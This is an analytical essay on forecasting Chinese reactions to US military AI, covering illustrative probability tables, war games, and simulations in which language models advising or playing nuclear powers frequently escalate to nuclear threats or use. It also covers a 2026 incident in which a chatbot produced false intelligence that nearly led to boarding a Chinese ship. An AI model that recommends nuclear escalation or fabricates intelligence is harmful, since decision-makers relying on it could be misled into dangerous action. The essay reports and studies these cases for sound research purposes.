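Fast upgrades can make an estimate obsolete. RAND concluded that short- to medium-range surveillance usually combines good deterrent value with a low risk of an aggressive response. But suppose drones watching disputed reefs receive an update that recognises mobile missile launchers. The system may now threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even though no new aircraft has arrived. The planner needs to repeat the estimate whenever the software gains an important function.

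Many AI systems have several uses. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) identifies five ways military AI could increase risk, including through its use in decision-making, uncrewed vehicles, surveillance and command networks. One model could contribute to all of these, so analysts may need to make several estimates of China's response to it.

Announcements can overstate capability. Contractors and AI companies have commercial reasons to advertise their systems' speed and power, and RAND treats heated rhetoric as a cause of alarm in itself. A later correction may not help if Chinese analysts see it as an attempt to hide a real weapon.

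### How to read the three forecasts

The probabilities in the following cases are illustrative judgements. They show what a complete forecast looks like, and no model produced them.

Each figure for levels 1 to 5 is the chance that this level will be the highest Chinese response to become public within a year, so these figures add up to 100 per cent. Each longer-term figure is the chance that, within five years, China will make a particular change that its officials or authoritative military texts link to the American capability. China could make several of these changes, so the longer-term figures do not add up to 100 per cent.

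The last figure is the chance that China visibly raises its nuclear readiness if a serious military crisis with the United States occurs during those five years. RAND's scale puts a heightened nuclear alert next to war, but China could disperse launchers in a crisis without intending to fight. In all three cases, the assumed chance without the American system is 30 per cent.

### AI decision support in American nuclear command

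Suppose the Pentagon announces that software will sort early-warning data and propose options to the officers who advise the president, but that a person will still make the decision. Existing plans include similar uses of AI. In 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network to connect sensors and forces across the armed services. AI is supposed to organise the incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with JADC2. They also describe contractors' applications that assign tasks to drones and propose how to attack targets.

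The plan does not prove that AI already processes nuclear warnings. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a way to measure the network's progress.

Only two of RAND's factors matter much here. Chinese officers may see a greater military threat if faster decisions could help Washington exploit a brief chance to strike. They may also see more hostile intent if American officials boast about speed. But the software does not affect Taiwan or Chinese trade, and no ally hosts it. It runs inside the American command system, whereas RAND's warning concerns weapons that can target the Chinese command system.

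China's behaviour in 2025 and 2026 suggests that its response would be mild. Chinese concern about faster American decisions has appeared mainly in military journals. A loud official protest would also invite questions about China's own work on early warning and rapid response, which China acknowledged in its November 2025 white paper. In the longer term, China would most plausibly imitate the initiative, although it was already interested in AI for early warning.

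An announcement that dropped the promise of human control would justify higher figures than these.

| Illustrative forecast: AI in US NC3 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Level 1, none or minor | 77% |
| Level 2, notable | 20% |
| Level 3, elevated | 2.5% |
| Level 4, severe | 0.4% |
| Level 5, maximal | 0.1% |
| Longer-term political change | 20% |
| Longer-term economic change | 3% |
| Longer-term military change | 35% |
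| Raised nuclear readiness in a crisis | 32% |

### AI missile tracking combined with Golden Dome

Suppose the Pentagon announces that AI can follow many of China's mobile launchers by combining satellite images with radio signals, just as parts of Golden Dome enter service. This would directly threaten China's second-strike capability, and software that finds launchers might also find mobile command posts. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted both systems because it was considering a first strike.

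Better tracking and better missile defence multiply each other's effects on the number of missiles China needs. Suppose China has 100 mobile missiles, expects half to survive an attack, and wants 40 to get past defences that can stop ten. It needs 50 survivors, so 100 missiles are enough. If AI tracking cuts the survival rate to 15 per cent, China needs about 333 missiles. If the survival rate stays at half but the defences can stop 100, it needs 280. If both happen, it needs about 933.

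These numbers are invented. Decoys or interference with satellites would be cheaper for China than 833 more missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system's attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. They warn that states might still become quick to launch nuclear weapons in a crisis if they feared a first strike, even if the fear was unjustified.

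China's reactions to American missile defence and space weapons have so far stayed low on RAND's scale. Chinese scholars criticised Golden Dome soon after its announcement. When Washington confirmed in September 2026 that it had weapons in orbit, China's foreign ministry called on it to uphold global strategic stability "with concrete actions" but did not mention Golden Dome (China Military, *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space*, 2026; see also Baptista, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*, 2026). A protest like this belongs at level 1. Xi and Trump still reaffirmed their formula for good relations that month.

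A more serious event followed in October, when China fired a weapon from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth. The evidence is a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), based on an account from three people familiar with the test. It is unclear whether the interception worked. The test fits one of Gunness and colleagues' examples of a level 2 response, an unpublicised test that American intelligence is likely to detect.

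The test may not have been a response to Golden Dome, although *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) connects the two. China launched the satellite, Shiyan-33, in March 2026, according to *China tests space-based weapon to intercept Earth-launched missile, alarms US* (2026), so the mission cannot have begun as a reply to Washington's statement in September. Such weapons usually take years to develop, so the programme may also be older than Golden Dome.

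For the combined system, level 2 is the most likely near-term response. Level 3 would become considerably more likely if Japan or South Korea hosted essential sensors, because Beijing could punish the host, as it punished South Korea over THAAD. The largest effect would probably come later, as China developed new weapons and improved its concealment.

| Illustrative forecast: missile tracking with Golden Dome | Probability |
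|---|---|
| Level 1, none or minor | 20% |
| Level 2, notable | 57% |
| Level 3, elevated | 20% |
| Level 4, severe | 2.5% |
| Level 5, maximal | 0.5% |
| Longer-term political change | 45% |
| Longer-term economic change | 15% |
| Longer-term military change | 85% |
| Raised nuclear readiness in a crisis | 45% |

### A lead in general-purpose models

In the last case, American companies keep a clear lead in general-purpose models and share their most dangerous discoveries with Washington first. Something close to this happened in 2026. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public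 and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers.

Chinese readers quickly learned the details. By 8 December, the Chinese trade press article *Anthropic与OpenAI确认密码学风险* (CBINEWS, 2026) had described how the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to publish. It also covered reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) might require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and ask to see important findings first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's efforts to a secret system of regulation.

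Beijing could see this secrecy as protective, since restricting the findings protects everyone who uses the affected cryptography, including people in China. It could also see a threat, since the NSA breaks foreign codes and the American government now knows about weaknesses that Chinese officials may not. The companies have not named the affected systems or published their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any military network is vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. A Chinese analyst relying on American statements would also have had difficulty judging the danger.

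China can reduce the danger by replacing vulnerable encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies plan to move their own systems off such encryption by mid-2027. But replacing it would not protect messages that an adversary had already recorded.

A lead in general-purpose models affects more of RAND's factors than the other two initiatives do. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six major risks from AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen put political security first, because hostile groups could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. That risk concerns the regime's legitimacy. Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities,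 which concerns the military threat. A month earlier, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) had reported private Chinese fears about a powerful model that China could not access.

Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His article is good evidence of official concern because he runs the ministry responsible for intelligence, but as a response it belongs at level 1.

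### Would China attack a programme it could not match?

Some analysts expect a much stronger reaction if one country seems about to win permanently. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a rival might even go to war if it believes that advanced AI would let another state dominate it, because waiting may look more dangerous than attacking. The incentive to attack is stronger if the leading state cannot credibly promise to hold back. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars over similar fears, and that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

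Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a large programme, and bombing American data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that might look harmless. Other scholars they cite argue that espionage could make any lead short-lived. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

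China's choice between sabotage and espionage depends heavily on whether espionage works. For example, if permanent American dominance would do China 100 units of harm, and Chinese leaders think it has a 20 per cent chance of happening, their expected loss is 20. Sabotage with a 30 per cent chance of preventing dominance would reduce that loss by 6, before counting the harm from retaliation. Espionage and imitation with a 50 per cent chance would reduce it by 10, so sabotage would be the worse choice even if the United States never retaliated.

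The answer could change if American models began improving themselves so fast that a stolen copy was soon out of date. Suppose the chance of dominance rose to 80 per cent and the success rate of espionage fell to 10 per cent. Sabotage would then reduce the expected harm by 24 and espionage by only 8. But if sabotage carried a 20 per cent risk of a nuclear war as harmful as American dominance, that risk would add 20 to the expected harm, more than the 16 that sabotage gained over espionage. At a 10 per cent risk, sabotage would be the better option. Small differences in what Chinese leaders believed could therefore determine which option they chose, and American planners would have little chance of observing those beliefs.

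Sabotage makes even less sense as a response to the cryptographic discoveries. Attacking a laboratory would not remove a mathematical weakness or erase what the US government already knows. China would gain more by stealing the findings, repeating the research and changing its own encryption. CBINEWS reports that American officials already worry about theft. Diplomacy has few downsides by comparison, and Beijing can pursue it while spying.

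In the forecast below, espionage is close to certain but may never become public. The chance of destructive sabotage that becomes public is about 2 per cent, and the chance of a physical attack on American data centres is well under 1 per cent. Better security at American laboratories would protect America's lead, but it would also make espionage less effective, and espionage is one of the main reasons for China not to attack.

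| Illustrative forecast: lead in general-purpose models | Probability |
|---|---|
| Level 1, none or minor | 40% |
| Level 2, notable | 38% |
| Level 3, elevated | 20% |
| Level 4, severe | 1.8% |
| Level 5, maximal | 0.2% |
| Longer-term political change | 60% |
| Longer-term economic change | 90% |
| Longer-term military change | 70% |
| Raised nuclear readiness in a crisis | 33% |

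## Testing forecasts with war games and simulated crises

A planner can test a forecast before a crisis by having people or software act out the Chinese side, or afterwards by comparing the stated probabilities with what China did. In a war game, players take the roles of opposing leaders or commanders and respond to each other's moves under a designer's rules. Suppose an American plan assumes that China will respond to a new missile-tracking system with a protest and some extra patrols. If the player acting for Beijing jams the system's satellites instead, the American team learns whether its plan still works. But one player's choice in one game doesn't show how likely China is to jam them.

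A war game can be valuable for exposing a flaw in a plan, even if it can't show how probable an outcome is. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that commanders could control nuclear escalation.

### Nuclear war games over Taiwan

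Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a war game of a 2028 Chinese invasion of Taiwan fifteen times. Each run had different players from the American national security community, and members of the intelligence community played China. Earlier games had mostly stopped at the first use of a nuclear weapon or scripted that use. In this game, the players could choose to use one and then had to deal with the consequences.

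In the war games described in Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, seven Chinese teams used nuclear weapons. According to the paper, the pressure to do so was greatest when the invasion of Taiwan was failing and defeat might threaten Communist Party rule. Three games ended in a nuclear exchange that destroyed cities and killed millions. Taipei Times (2024) reports that these exchanges followed nuclear attacks by one side on the other's tactical forces.

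In two runs, the American team launched a large nuclear attack on China's nuclear forces. Both times, enough mobile missiles survived for China to destroy several American cities and still get a favourable outcome. This result bears directly on AI missile tracking, but it depends on how many launchers the designers assumed would survive. If software could find more of them, planners would have to change that assumption and run the game again.

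*What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) rejects treating seven out of 15 as a 47 per cent chance of Chinese nuclear use. The designers wanted to study the military logic of nuclear use, so they cast the players as operational commanders and played down politics. Real political leaders might hold back out of fear or moral revulsion, or might use the weapons differently.

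In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ran a smaller exercise that produced almost the opposite advice. The exercise, Azure Dragon, had 15 participants and introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war over Taiwan in 2030. In *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, Keay and Peters (2026) conclude that America's initial reluctance to risk escalation was counterproductive and led to conventional defeat. Cancian, by contrast, concludes that diplomacy mattered more than nuclear threats and that a larger American arsenal would not have helped. He also names Heritage among the groups that want a larger arsenal.

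This can happen without either side rigging its game. But the Hoover Institution's *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* warns that planners can get the outcome they want by framing a game carefully, and that games often reveal more about the players than about the war. A planner who reads only one of these reports could easily mistake the effect of a design choice for a finding about China.

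In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023), Timothy Heath of RAND describes a more general problem with scenario design. A military question, such as how many ships survive a missile salvo, mainly needs data about armed forces, but whether a leader would escalate also depends on the economy, domestic politics, allies and what the war is about. Heath notes that designers usually fill in these other factors with present-day facts and then add a trigger for war. The players therefore inherit all the present incentives for peace, which makes their decisions about war hard to believe. He recommends basing scenarios on how great powers behaved before and during past wars.

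### Americans in Chinese roles

An American who plays Xi Jinping brings American ideas about what Xi wants. If the planners share those ideas, the game will appear to confirm their forecast. This is mirror-imaging again, but it is harder to spot because the planners see another person make the decision they expected from Xi.

In August 2025, 25 mostly US-based experts met at Syracuse University to plan an attack on Taiwan from Beijing's side. About half had expertise in the Chinese military or the Communist Party. Most arrived expecting China to open a war with a surprise strike on American forces. Once they had to plan the war themselves, they saw little sense in attacking the United States when it might otherwise stay out. The scenario they found most plausible combined precision strikes on Taiwan's military with generous surrender terms.

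The war game described in *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) shows that playing the other side can lead players to drop an assumption, but it does not show that the new assumption is correct. Michaels and Williams acknowledge that the players had biases and blind spots and may have overcorrected for American misunderstandings.

Players may also stay too close to what China has done before. CNAS (2023) ran two exercises on nuclear escalation over Taiwan, one set in 2030 with China holding more than 1,000 warheads. Both Chinese teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, which appears to cover the same exercises, says players on the Chinese side hesitated to depart from China's known nuclear posture. Those on the American side had trouble believing that China would use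 nuclear weapons at all. Such players are poorly suited to testing a forecast that a new American system will lead China to change its posture.

### A crisis with an AI weapon

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a Stanford University experiment in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a simulated US-China crisis. In the scenario, set in 2026, Chinese maritime militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The experimenters randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained.

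The second move assumed that the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Each team was again randomly assigned a version of China, which either sought to escalate or wanted to preserve the status quo.

The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not detectably affect the choices of the human teams of American advisers, but China's attitude did. Teams that had acted aggressively in the first move did so again 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had tried to calm the crisis. The game can't show how Beijing would react to such a misfire, because the designers wrote China's replies in advance.

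Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play the American teams. Those models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now of mainly historical interest.

### Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A language model can play many more games than a group of officials can. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of a tournament between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in scenarios that included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and fear of a first strike.

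On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

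In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error |
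|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 100% | 33% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% | 149 points |

The last column matters most for forecasting. Payne gave each action a value, up to 1,000 for strategic war, and measured how far each prediction was from what the opponent did. The average errors ranged from 85 to 149 points. Even the smallest is larger than the 45-point gap between major conventional operations, at 80, and the lowest level of nuclear signalling, at 125.

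The worst forecasts came from relying on an opponent's record. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, but became far more aggressive when a deadline made defeat certain. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack, citing its habit of not following through on its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into strategic war. An American forecast based on China's past restraint could fail in the same way if Chinese leaders thought they were about to lose Taiwan.

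The tournament is much weaker evidence of how often people would use nuclear weapons. Its rules always produced a winner, and some scenarios described a model's opportunity as one that might not come again, which gave the model little reason to concede anything. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. A critic in War on the Rocks argues that the study offers little insight into nuclear conflict under human control. League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar game between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

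### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

CSIS and the company Scale AI released the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark in August 2026 and later revised it. The benchmark names real countries and consists of 151 written scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In one scenario, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the AI model being tested has to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

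*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) varied which country made the decision and added sentences that made the threat sound worse, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 12.3 per cent of the time when advising China, 9.6 per cent for the United States and 31.1 per cent for North Korea. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

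The average for China combines very different results from individual models. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option for China in 6.4 per cent of answers and Zhipu's GLM in 19.6 per cent, so a planner's choice of model could triple the apparent danger. Both models are Chinese, which suggests that using a Chinese model would not solve the problem. Individual models were also often inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

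Even a consistent answer would be a recommendation rather than a forecast, because the prompts are about how a country should proceed. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. This shows that the models' training covered the policy, but it isn't evidence of whether Chinese leaders would keep to it.

### Can a model imitate Chinese leaders?

None of these experiments compared a model's imitation of Chinese leaders with real Chinese decisions or with Chinese players. Payne's countries were fictional, the benchmark includes no human answers, and Lamparth and colleagues' human players played advisers to an American president.

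Some Americans nevertheless want to use models this way. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes modelling individual Chinese leaders to estimate how likely each Chinese response is. In January 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026) published GPT-5.1 simulations of a US-China nuclear conflict. It ran each scenario 100 times, randomly varying assumptions such as alliance cohesion and regime stability. But the scenarios and much of the background material came from Azure Dragon, so the runs largely reuse the assumptions of one exercise with 15 people.

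*Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes the closest thing to a check on whether an AI can credibly simulate a state, though the scenario was an Arctic crisis. In November 2025, the institute, at George Mason University, had NATO defence attachés play against an AI adversary. If the AI convinced them, it may only have matched what they expected of an adversary.

Telling a model to act like a particular leader may not change its behaviour much. When Lamparth and colleagues described every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, the older models' choices did not change significantly. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to test them on Chinese decisions. Past cases are a poor test because a model has probably read about them already, including how China punished South Korea over THAAD. The model and its human competitors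 would both have to predict decisions that China has not yet made.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast's probabilities were from what happened. The outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the others count as 0. Each of these values is subtracted from the probability forecast for that outcome, and the squared differences are added up. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible.

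Suppose a planner gives a Chinese protest a probability of 0.6, economic pressure 0.3 and a military alert 0.1, and China applies economic pressure. The score is:

(0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86

Someone who knew nothing and gave each response a probability of one third would have scored 0.67, which is better, but this doesn't show that the planner's probabilities were wrong. Even if they were exactly right, the planner would score 0.26 after a protest, 0.86 after economic pressure and 1.26 after an alert. Over many similar cases the planner would average 0.54, but would still score worse than equal guesses in 40 per cent of them.

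The score also discourages false confidence. If the same planner claimed to be certain of a protest, the average score would rise to 0.8.

Calibration is a related test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If four out of ten such events happened, and the events were independent, the forecaster might just have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see four or more about 12 per cent of the time. If 40 out of 100 happened, luck would be a very poor explanation.

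A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. If China protested against 80 per cent of American announcements, a forecaster who put the chance of a protest at 80 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated, but planners would not learn which announcements would provoke one. Forecasters who can tell the cases apart get better Brier scores, so planners should compare their scores with those from always forecasting the base rate, as well as those from giving every outcome an equal chance.

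### Learning from smaller events

Serious crises are too rare to provide enough outcomes to test forecasts well. The illustrative forecast for AI missile tracking combined with Golden Dome put the chance of a severe Chinese response at 2.5 per cent. If that is right, planners would expect only one such response in 40 similar initiatives. A rival forecaster might put the chance at 0.5 per cent, a fifth as high, but after a year without a severe response the two forecasters' Brier scores would differ by only about 0.001.

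Forecasters can get more practice on smaller events. They might estimate the chance that China's foreign ministry will criticise Golden Dome by name before 31 March, that Beijing will cancel a scheduled military meeting, or that the PLA will publish a contract notice for decoy launchers. Each question needs a deadline and a named source for the answer, and forecasters must record their probabilities before the answer is known. Language models can answer the same questions, which would provide the missing check on how well they imitate Beijing.

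Forecasts of a hundred small events may provide much less information about a forecaster's skill than a hundred independent tests would. One quarrel over Taiwan could produce a protest, a cancelled meeting and a new export restriction in the same week, so a forecaster who foresaw the quarrel would seem to have been right three times. Planners can reduce this problem by grouping events that share a cause and by collecting forecasts over several years.

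The small events also have to resemble the large one. A foreign ministry spokesman can issue a protest, but an order to raise nuclear readiness would come from the Central Military Commission, so someone who predicts protests well may not predict such an order well. Contract notices for decoys and new tunnels at missile bases are closer to the military response that planners fear. If a forecaster does well on protests but badly on decoys and tunnels, planners have reason to trust the one-year part of an estimate more than the five-year part.

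## Writing contingency plans for AI-related incidents

A forecast of China's response matters to a contingency plan only if it changes what Americans would do. Suppose planners think Beijing might mistake a bomber exercise held just after an AI incident for preparation for a strike. They can put the exercise on a list of activities to postpone. They can also draft a reassuring message while lawyers and translators have time to check it, and choose indicators that would show whether Beijing believed it. Finally, they can settle in advance who may postpone the exercise and who may send the message.

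Even a rough forecast can justify a precaution that does little harm. If a dangerous misreading would do 100 units of harm and a two-day delay would do one, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of a misreading by more than one percentage point. Cancelling a patrol that protects Taiwan would do much more harm than the delay, so planners would need stronger evidence to justify it.

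### The October 2020 war scare

In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officials feared that Donald Trump would start a limited war with China to help his re-election. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, later gave Congress a timeline. According to Milley's memorandum, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, Chinese scholars were warning of such a plot by August. Washington had just hardened its position on China's claims in the South China Sea and closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. By mid-September PLA officials were saying that China's leaders were worried too.

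An American exercise in California made matters worse. Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021) describes airmen practising an island assault with MQ-9 drones while wearing patches that showed a drone over a red silhouette of China. An American military magazine published a photograph of the patches, and the Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, called them an "extremely arrogant provocation". Rumours spread that the United States would attack islands that China claims. Magnier's *Unanswered phones, missed signals* reports that Beijing feared an attack on the Spratly Islands, raised the PLA's readiness and launched large exercises.

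Washington learned of these fears partly from the PLA, which in mid-October accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. Pentagon officials also saw secret intelligence that Beijing was worried about a surprise strike because of its own intelligence reports. In *Mark Milley's crisis*, Axios quoted a source who said the Chinese seemed to be combining conspiracy theories with "bad intel from bad sources". On 21 October foreign media reported that all five of the PLA's regional commands were on high alert.

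Mark Esper, the defence secretary, had his policy office reassure Beijing through officials a couple of levels below him. They told Beijing not to read too much into events in Washington, said the United States did not intend to attack, and asked to keep lines of communication open. Good Morning America reports that Esper had a civilian official convey a message to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Esper also postponed a long-planned exercise in Asia until after the election. Covid quarantine rules had moved the deployment forward by a couple of weeks, and he thought it was a particularly bad time for the Chinese to see more American aircraft.

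On 22 October Esper told Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley and Li spoke eight days later. Milley wrote that such calls took "days if not weeks" to arrange, because his staff had to send each request through the American embassy in Beijing to a PLA office. By the time they spoke, China's defence ministry had made Esper's reassurance public. *Chinese, U.S. military chiefs hold crisis communication, says China defence ministry* (Yew, 2020) quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying that Esper had denied Washington was planning a drone attack. The spokesman also urged the United States to "walk the talk".

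Milley later described his message to Li as "We are not going to attack you", according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021). Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* reported that he had also promised to call Li before any attack. Milley confirmed telling Li that he would probably call, according to Fox News' *Gen. Milley grilled over Woodward book claims during Senate testimony*. But he denied that he would tip off an enemy about an actual plan, as Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials* reports.

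Milley's call did not end China's fear. Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November. The same month, Rear Admiral Michael Studeman, intelligence director of the American command for the region, made an unannounced visit to Taiwan. The South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction* cites a Chinese military source who says the PLA wondered whether some Pentagon officers supported a plot by Trump. The PLA questioned American attachés in Beijing and sent a messenger to the American consulate in Hong Kong. On 31 December it requested another call, which took place on 8 January, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol.

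### The dispute over the calls

Several of Trump's senior officials deny that there was a scare. The Washington Times (2021) reports that the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, and the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, said they had seen no intelligence of one. Ratcliffe argued that anything so serious would have reached the White House. Jim Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, said that the standard warning indicators did not support Milley's account. A former State Department official said that Beijing had long used talk of American attacks as propaganda.

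The denials are stronger evidence that China was not about to fight than that it was not afraid. The defence ministry's statement of 29 October 2020 shows that the two governments were already discussing a possible attack almost a year before the calls became a political issue in Washington. According to Griffing's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*, the Pentagon's 2021 report to Congress also says that China raised its readiness, deployed more forces and held a large drill. The report is not independent, because Milley was still the Pentagon's top officer. None of this shows how frightened China's leaders were, and they may have exaggerated their fear to get the United States to fly fewer patrols.

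Some of the denials are compatible with Milley's account. He testified that he had told Pompeo about the January call, but Pompeo could have known about the call without seeing the intelligence behind it.

Critics also accused Milley of going behind the president's back. Marco Rubio, then a senator, called for his dismissal. Milley's timeline shows that Esper ordered the October call and that civilian officials helped arrange both calls. It does not show that Trump knew, and Axios could not establish whether anyone had told him or the White House. A plan could have prevented much of this argument by stating in advance who had to approve a reassurance and when the president had to be told.

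### What knowing about the fear achieved

Esper sent a reassurance and postponed an exercise after learning that Beijing was afraid. Both steps were easy and sensible. But he learned of the fear late, because Chinese scholars had been voicing it since August and the Pentagon did not send its message until October.

There is little evidence that the calls prevented a war, or even calmed the PLA. Tian Shichen, who directs a military law centre in Beijing, thinks they helped both sides control front-line troops. Reports that the PLA was lowering its readiness appeared on 30 January 2021, ten days after Trump left office, so his departure explains the change at least as well as the calls do.

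Studeman's visit also shows how narrow the American precautions were. Postponing one exercise did little good if another part of the same armed forces could alarm Beijing a few weeks later. A list of activities to postpone should therefore cover official visits to Taiwan as well as ships and aircraft. China specialists should also check publicity, including items such as uniform patches that they would not normally be asked to approve.

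### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

During the American war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off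 the operation only after they looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

Accounts of the incident became more dramatic as other outlets repeated them.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The false report led American forces to prepare an interception | Four anonymous people, to CNN |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*; all four, according to Ynet |
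| The report "almost started a war" | One of CNN's sources |
| AI almost led the American military to start a war | The headline of Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* |
| The incident could have led to human extinction | Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* |

The sources support the claim that the United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship. A war would have required several more steps, such as deaths on board, a Chinese attack on American forces and an American decision to fight back. China might instead have protested, demanded the ship's release or restricted exports. No published evidence shows what Beijing would have done or whether it knew about the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that its destination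 is also unknown.

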